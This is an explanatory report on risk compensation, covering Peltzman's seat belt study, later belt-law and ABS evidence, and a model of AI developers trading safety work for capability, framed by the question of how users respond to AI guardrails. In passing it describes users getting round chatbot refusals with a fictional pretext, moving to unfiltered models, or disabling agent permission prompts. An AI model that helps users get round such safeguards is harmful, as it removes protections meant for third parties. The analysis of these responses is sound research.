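# Risk compensation and AI guardrails: do users offset or get round safeguards they dislike?

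## What is risk compensation, and when can it cancel a safeguard's benefit?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to behave less carefully when a safeguard lowers the harm they expect. Economists also call it offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) traces the idea back at least to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before. Chatbots and other AI products now have safeguards too, which raises the question of whether their users also become less careful.

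A driver whose new car has better brakes and a seat belt chime may drive exactly as she did before and get the full benefit of both. She may also follow the car in front more closely because she knows she can stop sooner, buckle the belt behind her back to silence the chime, or sell the car and go back to an old one without a chime. Similarly, if a chatbot declines to tell a user how much of a sedative is dangerous with alcohol, he may drop the matter, ask again and pretend the question is for a novel, or open a different chatbot that answers.

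People can respond to a safeguard in four ways: accept it, compensate for it, circumvent it (disable, evade or trick it while still using the product) or displace their activity to a product or place where it does not apply. Compensation is the hardest to find in the chatbot example. The user would have to reason that a chatbot so careful about sedatives must be careful about everything, and then stop checking what it tells him. That could happen, but it would have a different cause from the novel trick. Compensation comes from feeling protected, as with the driver who follows too closely. The driver with the belt behind her back feels obstructed, and psychologists have a separate theory, reactance, for the urge to take back a freedom that seems to be under threat.

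The AI safeguards at issue include refusals, in which the model declines a request, and partial compliance, in which it gives general information but withholds the detail a person would need to act on it. Filters are separate programs that screen requests or replies. Warnings are notices that an answer may be wrong or an action risky. A permission prompt appears when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending mail, stops and asks the user to approve its next action. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model at home and change it, including its safeguards.

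Unlike a seat belt, which protects its wearer, many AI safeguards restrict the user to protect other people. When a chatbot refuses to write malware, it protects the people whose computers the user might have attacked, but it doesn't make the user any safer. Risk compensation depends on feeling protected, and a refusal neither gives a would-be attacker that feeling nor removes his reason for asking. Peltzman made the same point about regulation in general in a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said regulation stops people from doing what they would otherwise want to do, but "it doesn't take the basic incentive away". Permission prompts are closer to seat belts, since the files an agent might delete usually belong to the user.

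### Two theories of why people compensate

In Peltzman's account, driving fast, late or tired gives drivers something they want (time, thrills, an extra hour at the party) but raises their chance of death. A safety device makes such driving less dangerous. If drivers changed nothing, their chance of death would fall by the full amount that engineers had calculated. But just as shoppers usually buy more of something when its price falls, drivers use some of the safety gain to go faster. As Vrolix points out, this account doesn't require drivers to end up in more danger than before the device came in, only less safe than the engineers had projected. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits the first version of the argument to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, who published it in 1970, and the fuller one to Peltzman.

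The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop at which Peltzman first presented the study, calls the effect an application of the law of demand. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, then about seven, asked to unbuckle to reach a book in the back. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. He had therefore been driving 10 to 15 miles an hour faster when she was buckled in. Henderson also insists on a limit to the claim. The law of demand implies that people buy more of a good when its price falls, but not that they spend more on it in total, so it does not imply that riskier driving will cancel a seat belt's benefit.

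In economic terms, whether risk compensation cancels a device's benefit depends on elasticity, which here measures how strongly drivers respond to a change in danger. If each 1% fall in the danger of a unit of risky driving leads to roughly e% more of it, a device that multiplies that danger by (1 − s) multiplies the amount of risky driving by (1 − s)^(−e). The driver's total risk is then (1 − s)^(1 − e) times what it was. When e is zero, the device delivers its full benefit, and when e is between zero and one, it delivers part of it. When e is one, the driver's risk is unchanged, and above one it is higher than before. The economic account allows any of these outcomes, so researchers have to measure e to find out which one occurs.

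Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, which they set by weighing what they expect to gain and lose from risky and cautious behaviour. They constantly compare this target with the risk they perceive, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory from Wilde's point of view by comparing it to a thermostat. Opening a window changes the temperature of the house for a while, but only a new setting changes it permanently. The entry also gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. If concern for health were the only thing holding smokers back, they would smoke twice as many, and each smoker would run the same risk as before. More people would also start smoking and fewer would quit.

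Peltzman's theory does not predict how much of a safeguard's benefit people offset by taking more risk, whereas Wilde's predicts that they offset virtually all of it in the long run, so that accidents per hour of exposure return to their old level. According to Wilde, only measures that change the level of risk people aim for, such as rewards for accident-free work, would have a lasting effect. His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers found the new arrangement frightening, then returned to their earlier rates as it became routine.

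Other data fit full homeostasis poorly. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, noted that American deaths per unit of distance were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and more than 800% higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstates. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, so differences in speed could explain part of these gaps. Evans argued that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could bring differences that large near zero, which seems right. The theory does have some experimental support. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reported driving-simulator results that fitted homeostasis and even included overcompensation. They also complained, fairly, that accident statistics make it hard to tell what else changed along with the safeguard.

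A more serious problem is that Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis can explain almost any result. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) describes this objection from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. Under the theory, steady accident numbers mean that people's target level of risk stayed the same, while a fall means that the target changed. Since Wilde gave no way to measure the target separately, no accident count could prove the theory wrong. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, takes a more testable approach. It separates compensation, a claim about behaviour that researchers can check by measuring how far apart people stand, from homeostasis, the claim that people try to hold their perceived risk steady. The study's full title describes the compensation as "at best partial".

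Evans also criticized the economists' speed-choice models that followed Peltzman, which assume that drivers weigh minutes saved against expected harm. Evans found it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45. This is a fair objection to the idea that people calculate, but it does less to weaken the prediction that drivers take more risks in safer cars, because a driver can learn to trust good brakes without calculating.

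### Hedlund's four conditions

If people compensate more for some safeguards than for others, it would help to know in advance which ones. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention workers, James Hedlund described compensation as people "using up" their additional safety through riskier actions, and proposed four conditions for it. Vrolix lists these conditions with a rule of thumb for each.

People compensate for a safeguard only if they notice it. They also have to feel its effect, physically or mentally. Better brakes change how the pedal responds, and some devices make people feel safer while others leave them indifferent. People also need something to gain from behaving differently and enough control to do so. A worker under close supervision has little freedom to take advantage of extra safety, whereas a driver on an open road, where police enforce few of the laws rigorously, has a good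 deal.

Evans's survey of road studies supports the condition on visibility. Evans found no measurable response to changes that road users could not see, such as the reinforcing beams inside car doors, which few drivers know are there. Evans also found that drivers respond far more to changes they feel on every trip, such as those in braking, handling and grip, than to devices that matter only in a crash. Evans's explanation was that death on the road is too improbable and abstract to govern behaviour from minute to minute, and that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed. Elvik likewise expected more compensation for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make them less severe.

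AI safeguards differ widely in how well they meet these conditions. Most users will never notice that a developer left dangerous material out of a model's training data, so they have little to compensate for. Users notice refusals immediately, but experience them as an obstacle, not protection. If they have a motive and some control, that leads to circumvention or displacement. Agents can meet all of the conditions for compensation proper. For example, a coding agent might work inside a sealed-off copy of the user's files, where its mistakes do no damage. The user sees the protection and benefits from it every day, saves time by supervising less, and is free to do so.

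### How much compensation would it take?

Let a safeguard cut the harm from each unit of risky activity by a share s, and let people respond by raising that activity by a share b. The harm that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − s)(1 + b).

The engineers expected to remove s. The safeguard has in fact removed 1 − (1 − s)(1 + b), which works out at s − b(1 − s). The offset, meaning the share of the expected benefit that behaviour has eaten up, is therefore

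b(1 − s)/s.

If the safeguard halves the harm (s = 0.5) and people take 10% more risk (b = 0.1), the remaining harm is 0.55 and the offset is 10%. The benefit is completely cancelled when b reaches s/(1 − s). At s = 0.5 that is 1, so people would have to double their risky activity. If the safeguard removes 90% of the harm, they would have to do ten times as much. If it removes only 10%, an increase of about 11% is enough, so compensation is mainly a threat to weak safeguards.

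Risk compensation is a greater threat to weak safeguards that people believe are strong, because the response b depends on how well people think the safeguard works, while s is its actual effect. Suppose users think a safeguard halves the harm and take 10% more risk, but it removes only 5%. The remaining harm is 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045 times what it would have been without the safeguard. Something similar may have happened with the painted pedestrian crossings that Evans discusses. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans thought the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that wasn't justified by how approaching drivers behaved.

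Evans used an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change the engineers expected, so the offset is −f. Evans found road studies across the whole range, from safeguards that did better than expected to ones that reduced safety, like the crossings. One experiment found a large but incomplete offset. Drivers waited at a junction in a car that the experimenters could set to accelerate briskly or sluggishly, and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming vehicle. The brisker setting gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the extra margin.

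All this counts only harm to the person the safeguard protects. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers take 10% more risk, harm to people outside the car rises by the full 10%, even as harm to the drivers falls by 45%. Peltzman's data seemed to show such a shift in harm from drivers to people outside the car. Whether total harm rises depends on how much of the original harm fell on outsiders. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the total rises only if they bore more than about 82% of it.

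### When people escape the safeguard

Circumvention and displacement need a different formula, because people who escape lose the whole protection. Let a share c of the risky activity escape, and let it then do m times its original harm. With no compensation among those who stay, the remaining harm is

(1 − c)(1 − s) + cm.

If 10% escapes from a safeguard that halves harm, and does no more damage outside than it did before (m = 1), the remaining harm is 0.45 + 0.10, or 0.55, the same as in the compensation example. In general, when m = 1 the offset equals c, and escape can never do worse than undo the safeguard. For a net loss, the activity has to become more harmful by escaping. The remaining harm exceeds 1 when

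m > 1 + s(1 − c)/c.

| Share of risky activity that escapes (c) | Net harm if m exceeds, for s = 0.5 | Net harm if m exceeds, for s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10.5 | 18.1 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The value of m could plausibly be above 1. A user who moves to an unfiltered chatbot because of one silly refusal also loses every other safeguard, including those he never objected to. Someone who turns off permission prompts because most are trivial also loses the one that could have prevented damage to a database. But m can also be below 1 if the alternative is a weaker model that gives worse help.

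The share c measures risky activity weighted by the harm it does, so the number of users who escape can be a badly misleading guide to it. Suppose that 2% of users account for 60% of the potential harm, and that exactly those 2% find a way round the safeguard. Then c is 0.6. A safeguard that halves the harm from everyone else leaves 80% of the total in place even at m = 1, and it becomes a net loss once m passes about 1.33. It is just as possible for c to be tiny when many users escape, if most of them wanted something harmless that the model should never have refused.

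### Can compensation exceed the whole benefit?

Offsets above 100% sound like irrational behaviour. The economist Philip Trammell has a small model in which a perfectly rational actor produces them. The actor is a company developing AI, though Trammell notes that the mathematics would fit anyone who deploys anything risky. Others have done an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses a level of capability C. The chance that the system turns out safe is e^(−C/S): more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If all goes well the company gets a payoff of C + k, and in a catastrophe it gets zero. The constant k is the value of life without AI, compared with the catastrophe. The company maximises

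e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

and setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is below k. At that choice the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. If k is zero, survival is e^(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anybody does, because the company converts all of it into capability. If the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, k is positive and the company more than offsets the safety work. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, and survival drops from 61% to 47%. In the earlier terms, the work halves the danger of each unit of capability (s = 0.5), but the company triples the number of units (b = 2). The offset is partial only if the company thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe, which makes k negative. With k = −1, the same doubling of safety work raises survival from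 22% to 29%.

A positive k is surely the normal case, so the model would be alarming if it described the real world. Its strongest assumption is that the payoff from more capability grows without limit. Trammell relaxes this by capping C. If k stays at 1 and C can go no higher than 3, raising S from 4 to 10 lifts survival from 47% to 74%, because the company can't respond to the extra safety by raising C any further. Aviation probably followed such a curve. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety work made flying common and so led to more deaths. Later work mostly made flights safer, since passengers gain little from riskier flying.

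A reader of the model raised a fundamental objection. Compensation on this scale requires that people were previously holding back a great deal out of fear. If AI companies were already going at nearly full speed, safety work could not make them much more reckless, so it would simply make things safer. The reader thought this was the case at the time of their discussion. Trammell largely agreed, but expected restraint to matter more once systems offered enormous gains along with enormous dangers.

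The objection also applies to individual users. It suggests asking how much caution they could still give up, which is a more useful test than asking whether they feel safe. Someone who already runs an agent's code without reading it has no caution left to give up. But a convincing safeguard could lead someone who keeps the agent off their work computer, for fear of what it might delete, to start using it there. Trammell's example of drivers who hold back a lot is stock-car racers, for whom a little more speed can decide the race. Ordinary motorists hold back less and have less to gain from driving faster.

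## Did seat belt rules make driving more dangerous for others?

Seat belt rules probably didn't make driving much more dangerous for others. Peltzman's 1975 study, still the best-known evidence that ordinary drivers compensate, concluded that they had offset the whole benefit of the new American safety rules, partly through greater harm to pedestrians. Most later researchers, working with better data, found that the rules saved lives and did little or no extra harm to people outside the car. Their estimates are consistent with some compensation, but not with a complete offset.

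### Peltzman's forecast

In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies, which assumed that people would drive as before, implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment, or equivalently that the equipment would cut deaths by about 17%.

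Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He related death rates from before the rules to economic, demographic and other factors, and used the resulting equations to forecast deaths for the years after. If the engineers were right, the actual count should have been about 17% below this forecast. Peltzman recalled in the 2016 interview that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". In the study's abstract, which LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reprints, he called the offset "virtually complete".

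Peltzman then looked at who had died. The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents, as you would expect if drivers were using their extra protection to drive with more "intensity", his word for speed, thrills and the like.

LibreTexts gives a small model in which a rational driver offsets the whole safety gain. Let r be the risk of an accident and S the safety of the car, and suppose that accepting risk r allows a driving intensity of S × r. If the driver wants to maximise (1 − r) × S × r, the best choice of r is one half, whatever S is. Doubling the car's safety therefore doubles the driving intensity and leaves the risk unchanged. This result follows from the preferences chosen for the driver, which build in an elasticity of driving intensity with respect to safety of exactly one.

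Peltzman's own summary shows two weaknesses in his evidence. He found a shift in deaths from occupants to pedestrians when he compared years, but not when he compared places. His "offset" also included safety that people would have bought without any rules. If carmakers would have sold padded dashboards anyway, a comparison with the forecast attributes none of their benefit to the rules, even if nobody drives differently. That would be a good argument against regulation, but it isn't risk compensation. Peltzman (1975) was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a booklet published that December, which described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

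It is also unclear what drivers would have been responding to. The rules required carmakers to install belts but didn't require anyone to wear them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put national belt use at only 19% as late as 1985. A driver who doesn't wear a belt has no reason to feel protected by it. Most of the other equipment was out of sight or did nothing until a crash, and Evans found little response to either kind of device.

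### The dispute over Peltzman's figures

Critics attacked the forecast first because the whole result depended on it. Joksch and Peltzman (1976) debated it in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and he found Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record. He also built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily one can misuse a trend.

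Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticised Peltzman for using death rates that combined very different road users, and poor proxies (stand-ins for things he could not measure directly). In particular, Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with pedestrians as people outside the car. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians and 200 motorcyclists die in one year, and that motorcycling then doubles in popularity. If motorcyclist deaths also double, deaths outside cars rise by about 17%, even though car drivers have not changed how they drive.

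When Robertson adjusted the model for the number of cars and motorcycles involved and removed the distorting proxies, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. Car occupants' deaths had fallen substantially, and the rules had not affected pedestrian deaths. This seriously weakens Peltzman's account, because pedestrian deaths were his main evidence that drivers had changed their behaviour.

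In the 2016 interview, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in as a term paper to redo it. But he maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. That fairly describes most economists, though Robertson had rejected the theory of driver behaviour as well.

Economists who reran the analysis in the 1980s mostly got results closer to Robertson's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also compared deaths over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering benefit of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. A few years later, however, Garbacz used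 figures on actual belt use and found that more belt use was associated with more deaths.

### State belt laws as natural experiments

Garbacz's later result probably came from treating belt use as if it were assigned at random. People choose whether to buckle up, and they are more likely to do so where or when driving is dangerous. A state with icy roads may therefore have high belt use and many deaths, even if belts caused none of them. States may also campaign for belt use after a year with many deaths.

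Cohen and Einav found a good way to avoid this problem in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). In December 1984, New York introduced the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over roughly the next eleven years. Cohen and Einav collected data on belt use and road deaths for all the states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Most of the belt use data came from counts by observers at intersections.

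They first compared states with one another, adjusting for things like income, age and traffic density but otherwise treating all states alike. Next they compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. This accounts for the icy roads but not the campaigns. Finally, they estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use and tested whether deaths changed with the part of the rise that the laws caused. Belt use rose by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else (secondary enforcement), and by about 22 points where they could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement).

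The table gives their estimates of how deaths per mile change when belt use rises by 1%.

| Comparison | Deaths of car occupants | Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple comparison | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only the change in belt use due to the laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The simple comparison is weaker support for Peltzman than it looks, because it also suggests that belts kill the people wearing them. When Cohen and Einav isolated the effect of the laws, they found that belts clearly protected occupants and had no detectable effect on anyone else. They also found no detectable effect on pedestrians alone, or on the number of accidents in the 17 states where they had those figures.

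This method works only if the laws affected deaths through belt use alone, and if states didn't pass them because deaths were already rising. Cohen and Einav argue that when states passed the laws depended mostly on crowded legislative calendars and disputes over individual rights, and they found no sign that trends in deaths predicted when a state would act. Four states repealed their laws and reinstated them within two years. Belt use fell drastically after repeal and recovered as soon as the laws returned, so the laws were causing the changes in belt use.

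A null result is still compatible with a fair amount of harm. A second version of the analysis, which assumes that each extra percentage point of belt use has the same effect, gives an estimate of about one extra death outside the car for every seven occupants saved. That estimate is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the top of its 95% margin of error is about two deaths for every five occupants saved. In the version shown in the table, the equivalent upper limit is roughly one for every five. So Cohen and Einav's data rule out the idea that belts merely moved deaths from drivers to pedestrians, but they don't rule out a moderate shift.

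However, when Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, ignoring belt use, deaths outside the car were about 9% higher under laws that had primary enforcement from the start. The increase disappeared in the other version of the analysis, but remained when they added belt use to the equation. If wearing belts had made drivers more reckless, adding belt use should have accounted for the increase. They concluded that something else was responsible, but could not say what.

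Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that primary enforcement reduces occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, while the estimates for secondary enforcement were smaller and less reliable. Their main analysis showed no effect on pedestrians and cyclists, and the increase seen in the earlier data was no longer statistically significant once they added the extra years. But in three of the four versions that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. On balance, the evidence still favours little or no compensation, but less certainly than the main results alone would suggest.

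### Does a disappointing result prove compensation?

Belt laws saved fewer lives than officials had promised. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. People often argue from this gap that drivers must have compensated, but Cohen and Einav trace it to the agency's arithmetic. The agency calculated the effect of belts using the rate of belt use among drivers in fatal accidents, then applied it to the national rate, which comes from roadside counts. Observers generally make those counts in daylight in the middle of the week, and the people they see are surely not much like those who crash at two on a Sunday morning.

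Seat belt laws also tend to persuade safer drivers to belt up. Suppose that belts halve the risk of death, and that a law persuades another 20% of drivers to wear them. One might expect deaths to fall by 10%, but if the newly belted are cautious, law-abiding people who account for only 10% of deaths, the fall is 5%. The benefit is half of what was expected, even though no one has started driving more dangerously. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans called this selective recruitment. After allowing for it and for realistic changes in belt use, Evans found that the lives saved were about what one would expect with no risk compensation.

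Maheshri and Winston argue that the gap reflects behaviour, at least in part. They object to studies based on police accident reports, which contain only drivers who have crashed. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 unbelted drivers crash and 10 die. Another 1,000 drivers wear belts and feel safe enough to drive more aggressively, so 140 crash and, on average, 7.7 die. The police reports would show belts cutting the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, but each driver's overall chance of dying falls by only 23%. The reports can't show that the belted group had 40 extra crashes, or how many accidents careful drivers avoided. Anyone who judges an AI safeguard only from reports of things that went wrong will have the same problem.

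This criticism is sound, and it applies equally to crash tests, which can't measure whether people drive faster when they wear belts. Maheshri and Winston think only studies of whole populations, such as Cohen and Einav's, reliably estimate the effect of belts on the road. They argue that the other methods are badly misleading because they produce estimates that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while the estimate from population studies is about 10%.

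That comparison exaggerates the gap. The low figures are elasticities like those in the table, which measure how total deaths respond to a 1% rise in belt use. They depend on how many people already wear belts. If belts cut the wearer's risk by 45% and half of all people wear them, a 1% rise in use reduces deaths by about 0.29%, even if nobody compensates. Cohen and Einav estimated 0.13%, which corresponds to a cut of about 23% in the wearer's risk. The two kinds of study differ by a factor of about two, rather than four or more.

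If compensation explained all of that remaining difference, belted drivers would have to crash about 40% more often, as in the example. An increase that large should also have killed many more pedestrians. Cohen and Einav found no sign of that, although their margins of error are just wide enough to allow it. More direct observations of drivers make such an increase very unlikely. Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers didn't systematically change their speed when they put belts on or took them off. Maheshri and Winston would object that people on a test track face no real danger, but Evans also cites field studies in which drivers who wore belts because the law required it drove much like unbelted drivers.

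Maheshri and Winston also cite as evidence that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while American road deaths fell by only about 2%. They admit that this comparison holds nothing else constant, but say it is difficult to think of other changes that could have masked a large benefit. Mobile phones are an obvious candidate. LibreTexts mentions phone use and texting as suspected reasons why the death rate stopped falling after 2009.

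### Racing drivers

The best evidence for Peltzman's theory comes from motor racing. Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where the organisers mandate the safety equipment, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer. This removes most of the distortion caused by differences in who wears a belt and where they drive.

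Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) describes a study of races from 1972 to 1993, in which a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. By the offset formula, the extra recklessness cancelled about 18% of the expected benefit. Five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars got safer. Still, even in these races drivers kept most of the extra safety, and injuries fell.

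In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a rule that required race car drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but there were more accidents in each race and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Peltzman thought he had seen the same pattern on public roads.

Formula One drivers seem to have offset the entire benefit of safety changes made between 1963 and 1973. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that these changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving an accident than to safety improvements in general, whereas Evans's evidence suggests that ordinary drivers do the reverse.

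This difference makes sense given the risks and rewards of racing. In the Indianapolis 500, drivers historically died at about 1,400 times the rate of ordinary motorists per mile, so they had to weigh the prospect of death every time they raced. They are also paid for speed and, as Trammell noted, have much more to gain from a little extra speed than ordinary motorists do. Evans thought it implausible that the processes governing racing drivers would also govern normal driving on a smaller scale. That may be too strong, since motorists respond to better brakes too, but an offset measured on a racetrack is probably a poor guide to how seat belts affect ordinary driving.

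### How large could the offset be?

For seat belts, Evans put the offset between minus 20% and 10%. A negative offset would mean that belts make people drive more carefully, perhaps because fastening one reminds them that they could crash. Cohen and Einav's margins of error are wider, and include up to two extra deaths outside the car for every five lives saved inside it. Their central estimates range from a slight fall in deaths outside the car to about one extra death for every seven lives saved inside. NASCAR drivers, who had prize money at stake, had an offset of about a fifth, which is probably on the high side for ordinary motorists wearing belts. Only the Formula One drivers of 1963 to 1973 came close to the complete offset that Peltzman described.

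## Did drivers with anti-lock brakes take more risks?

Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo drove less cautiously in cars with anti-lock brakes (ABS), and in Munich those cars crashed about as often as cars without ABS. Studies of ordinary American motorists found little or no such change in behaviour. Yet in the early 1990s, American cars with ABS ran off the road more often than those without it, and researchers spent the rest of the decade trying to find out whether recklessness, misuse of the brakes or something else was responsible.

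### What anti-lock brakes do

When a driver brakes hard with ordinary brakes, the wheels can lock, meaning that they stop turning while the car is still sliding. If the front wheels lock, the car goes straight ahead whichever way the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it may spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses the lock-up, then releases and reapplies the brakes far faster than a driver could pump the pedal. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes tests in which drivers with ABS could still steer during panic braking. Cars with ABS stopped in a much shorter distance on wet roads and a slightly shorter one on dry roads, but a considerably longer one on gravel.

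Seat belts help only once a crash has begun, whereas ABS changes what the car can do beforehand. Drivers can use this to save time by following more closely or braking later. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that drivers notice at once when they arrive sooner, but can hardly notice that some type of accident now threatens them once in 150 years instead of once in 100. ABS therefore meets Hedlund's conditions for compensation better than seat belts do.

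However, drivers feel ABS working only when they brake very hard. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a test-track experiment in which a Styrofoam car suddenly moved into the driver's path. On dry pavement, 69% of drivers didn't press the pedal hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels. So an ordinary motorist could own a car for a long time without learning much about its brakes, but a taxi driver who works through the winter would probably learn sooner.

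### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that ABS would not reduce crashes in the long run. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. The cars were otherwise identical, according to Vrolix. The crash data covered 1981 to 1983, and in 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied acceleration, driving behaviour and the drivers' attitudes.

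The taxis with ABS had slightly more crashes than the others, though the difference could easily have been chance. They had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. Their drivers braked extremely hard more often, turned more sharply in curves, kept less accurately to their lanes, drove with a shorter view of the road ahead and went faster. They also caused more traffic conflicts, in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of the company's records, the taxis with ABS had more crashes on slippery roads, where ABS should have helped most.

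An earlier German study had predicted that universal ABS would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Under the compensation formula, drivers would have to take only 11 to 18% more risk to cancel that benefit, so a complete offset is plausible. But Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, judged the Munich offset partial, because the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. Vrolix's account supports this view less, since the further year of records showed no difference in severity.

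The crash totals are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each group had 400 crashes, for example, chance alone would often produce a difference of around 7%, so a real reduction of 10% could go undetected. The changes in driving style are better evidence that the Munich drivers compensated.

Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found a similar response in Norway. They filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with ABS drove an average of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 80 kilometres an hour, the difference is about 13 metres. The taxis with ABS weren't faster, perhaps because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed.

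Nobody had assigned the Oslo taxis to drivers at random, so drivers with and without ABS may have differed in other ways. Those with ABS also wore seat belts less often and changed lanes less, but the researchers thought that the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars might explain both. They gave more weight to the shorter gaps, which they took as support for their hypothesis that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices, such as airbags, that make injuries less severe. The small response to seat belts fits this hypothesis. But taxi drivers, like racing drivers, have more to gain from speed than most people, so neither study shows how the average motorist would respond.

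### Why did more American cars run off the road?

Kahane compared the first two model years of cars with ABS with the last two years of the same models without it. On wet roads, cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles and 14% fewer non-fatal ones. They also had 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. But fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 28% and non-fatal ones by 19%. The increases were even larger for rollovers and for cars that slid sideways into trees or other fixed objects. Overall, ABS had almost no effect on the number of fatal or non-fatal crashes.

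Insurance data showed the same lack of overall benefit. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles both before and after the introduction of ABS, and the average claim changed little. Issues in Science and Technology concluded from this and from studies of driving behaviour that drivers had traded the whole safety benefit for mobility. Kahane's figures don't rule that out, but we can't tell from the total whether drivers chose to take more risks or had trouble with their brakes.

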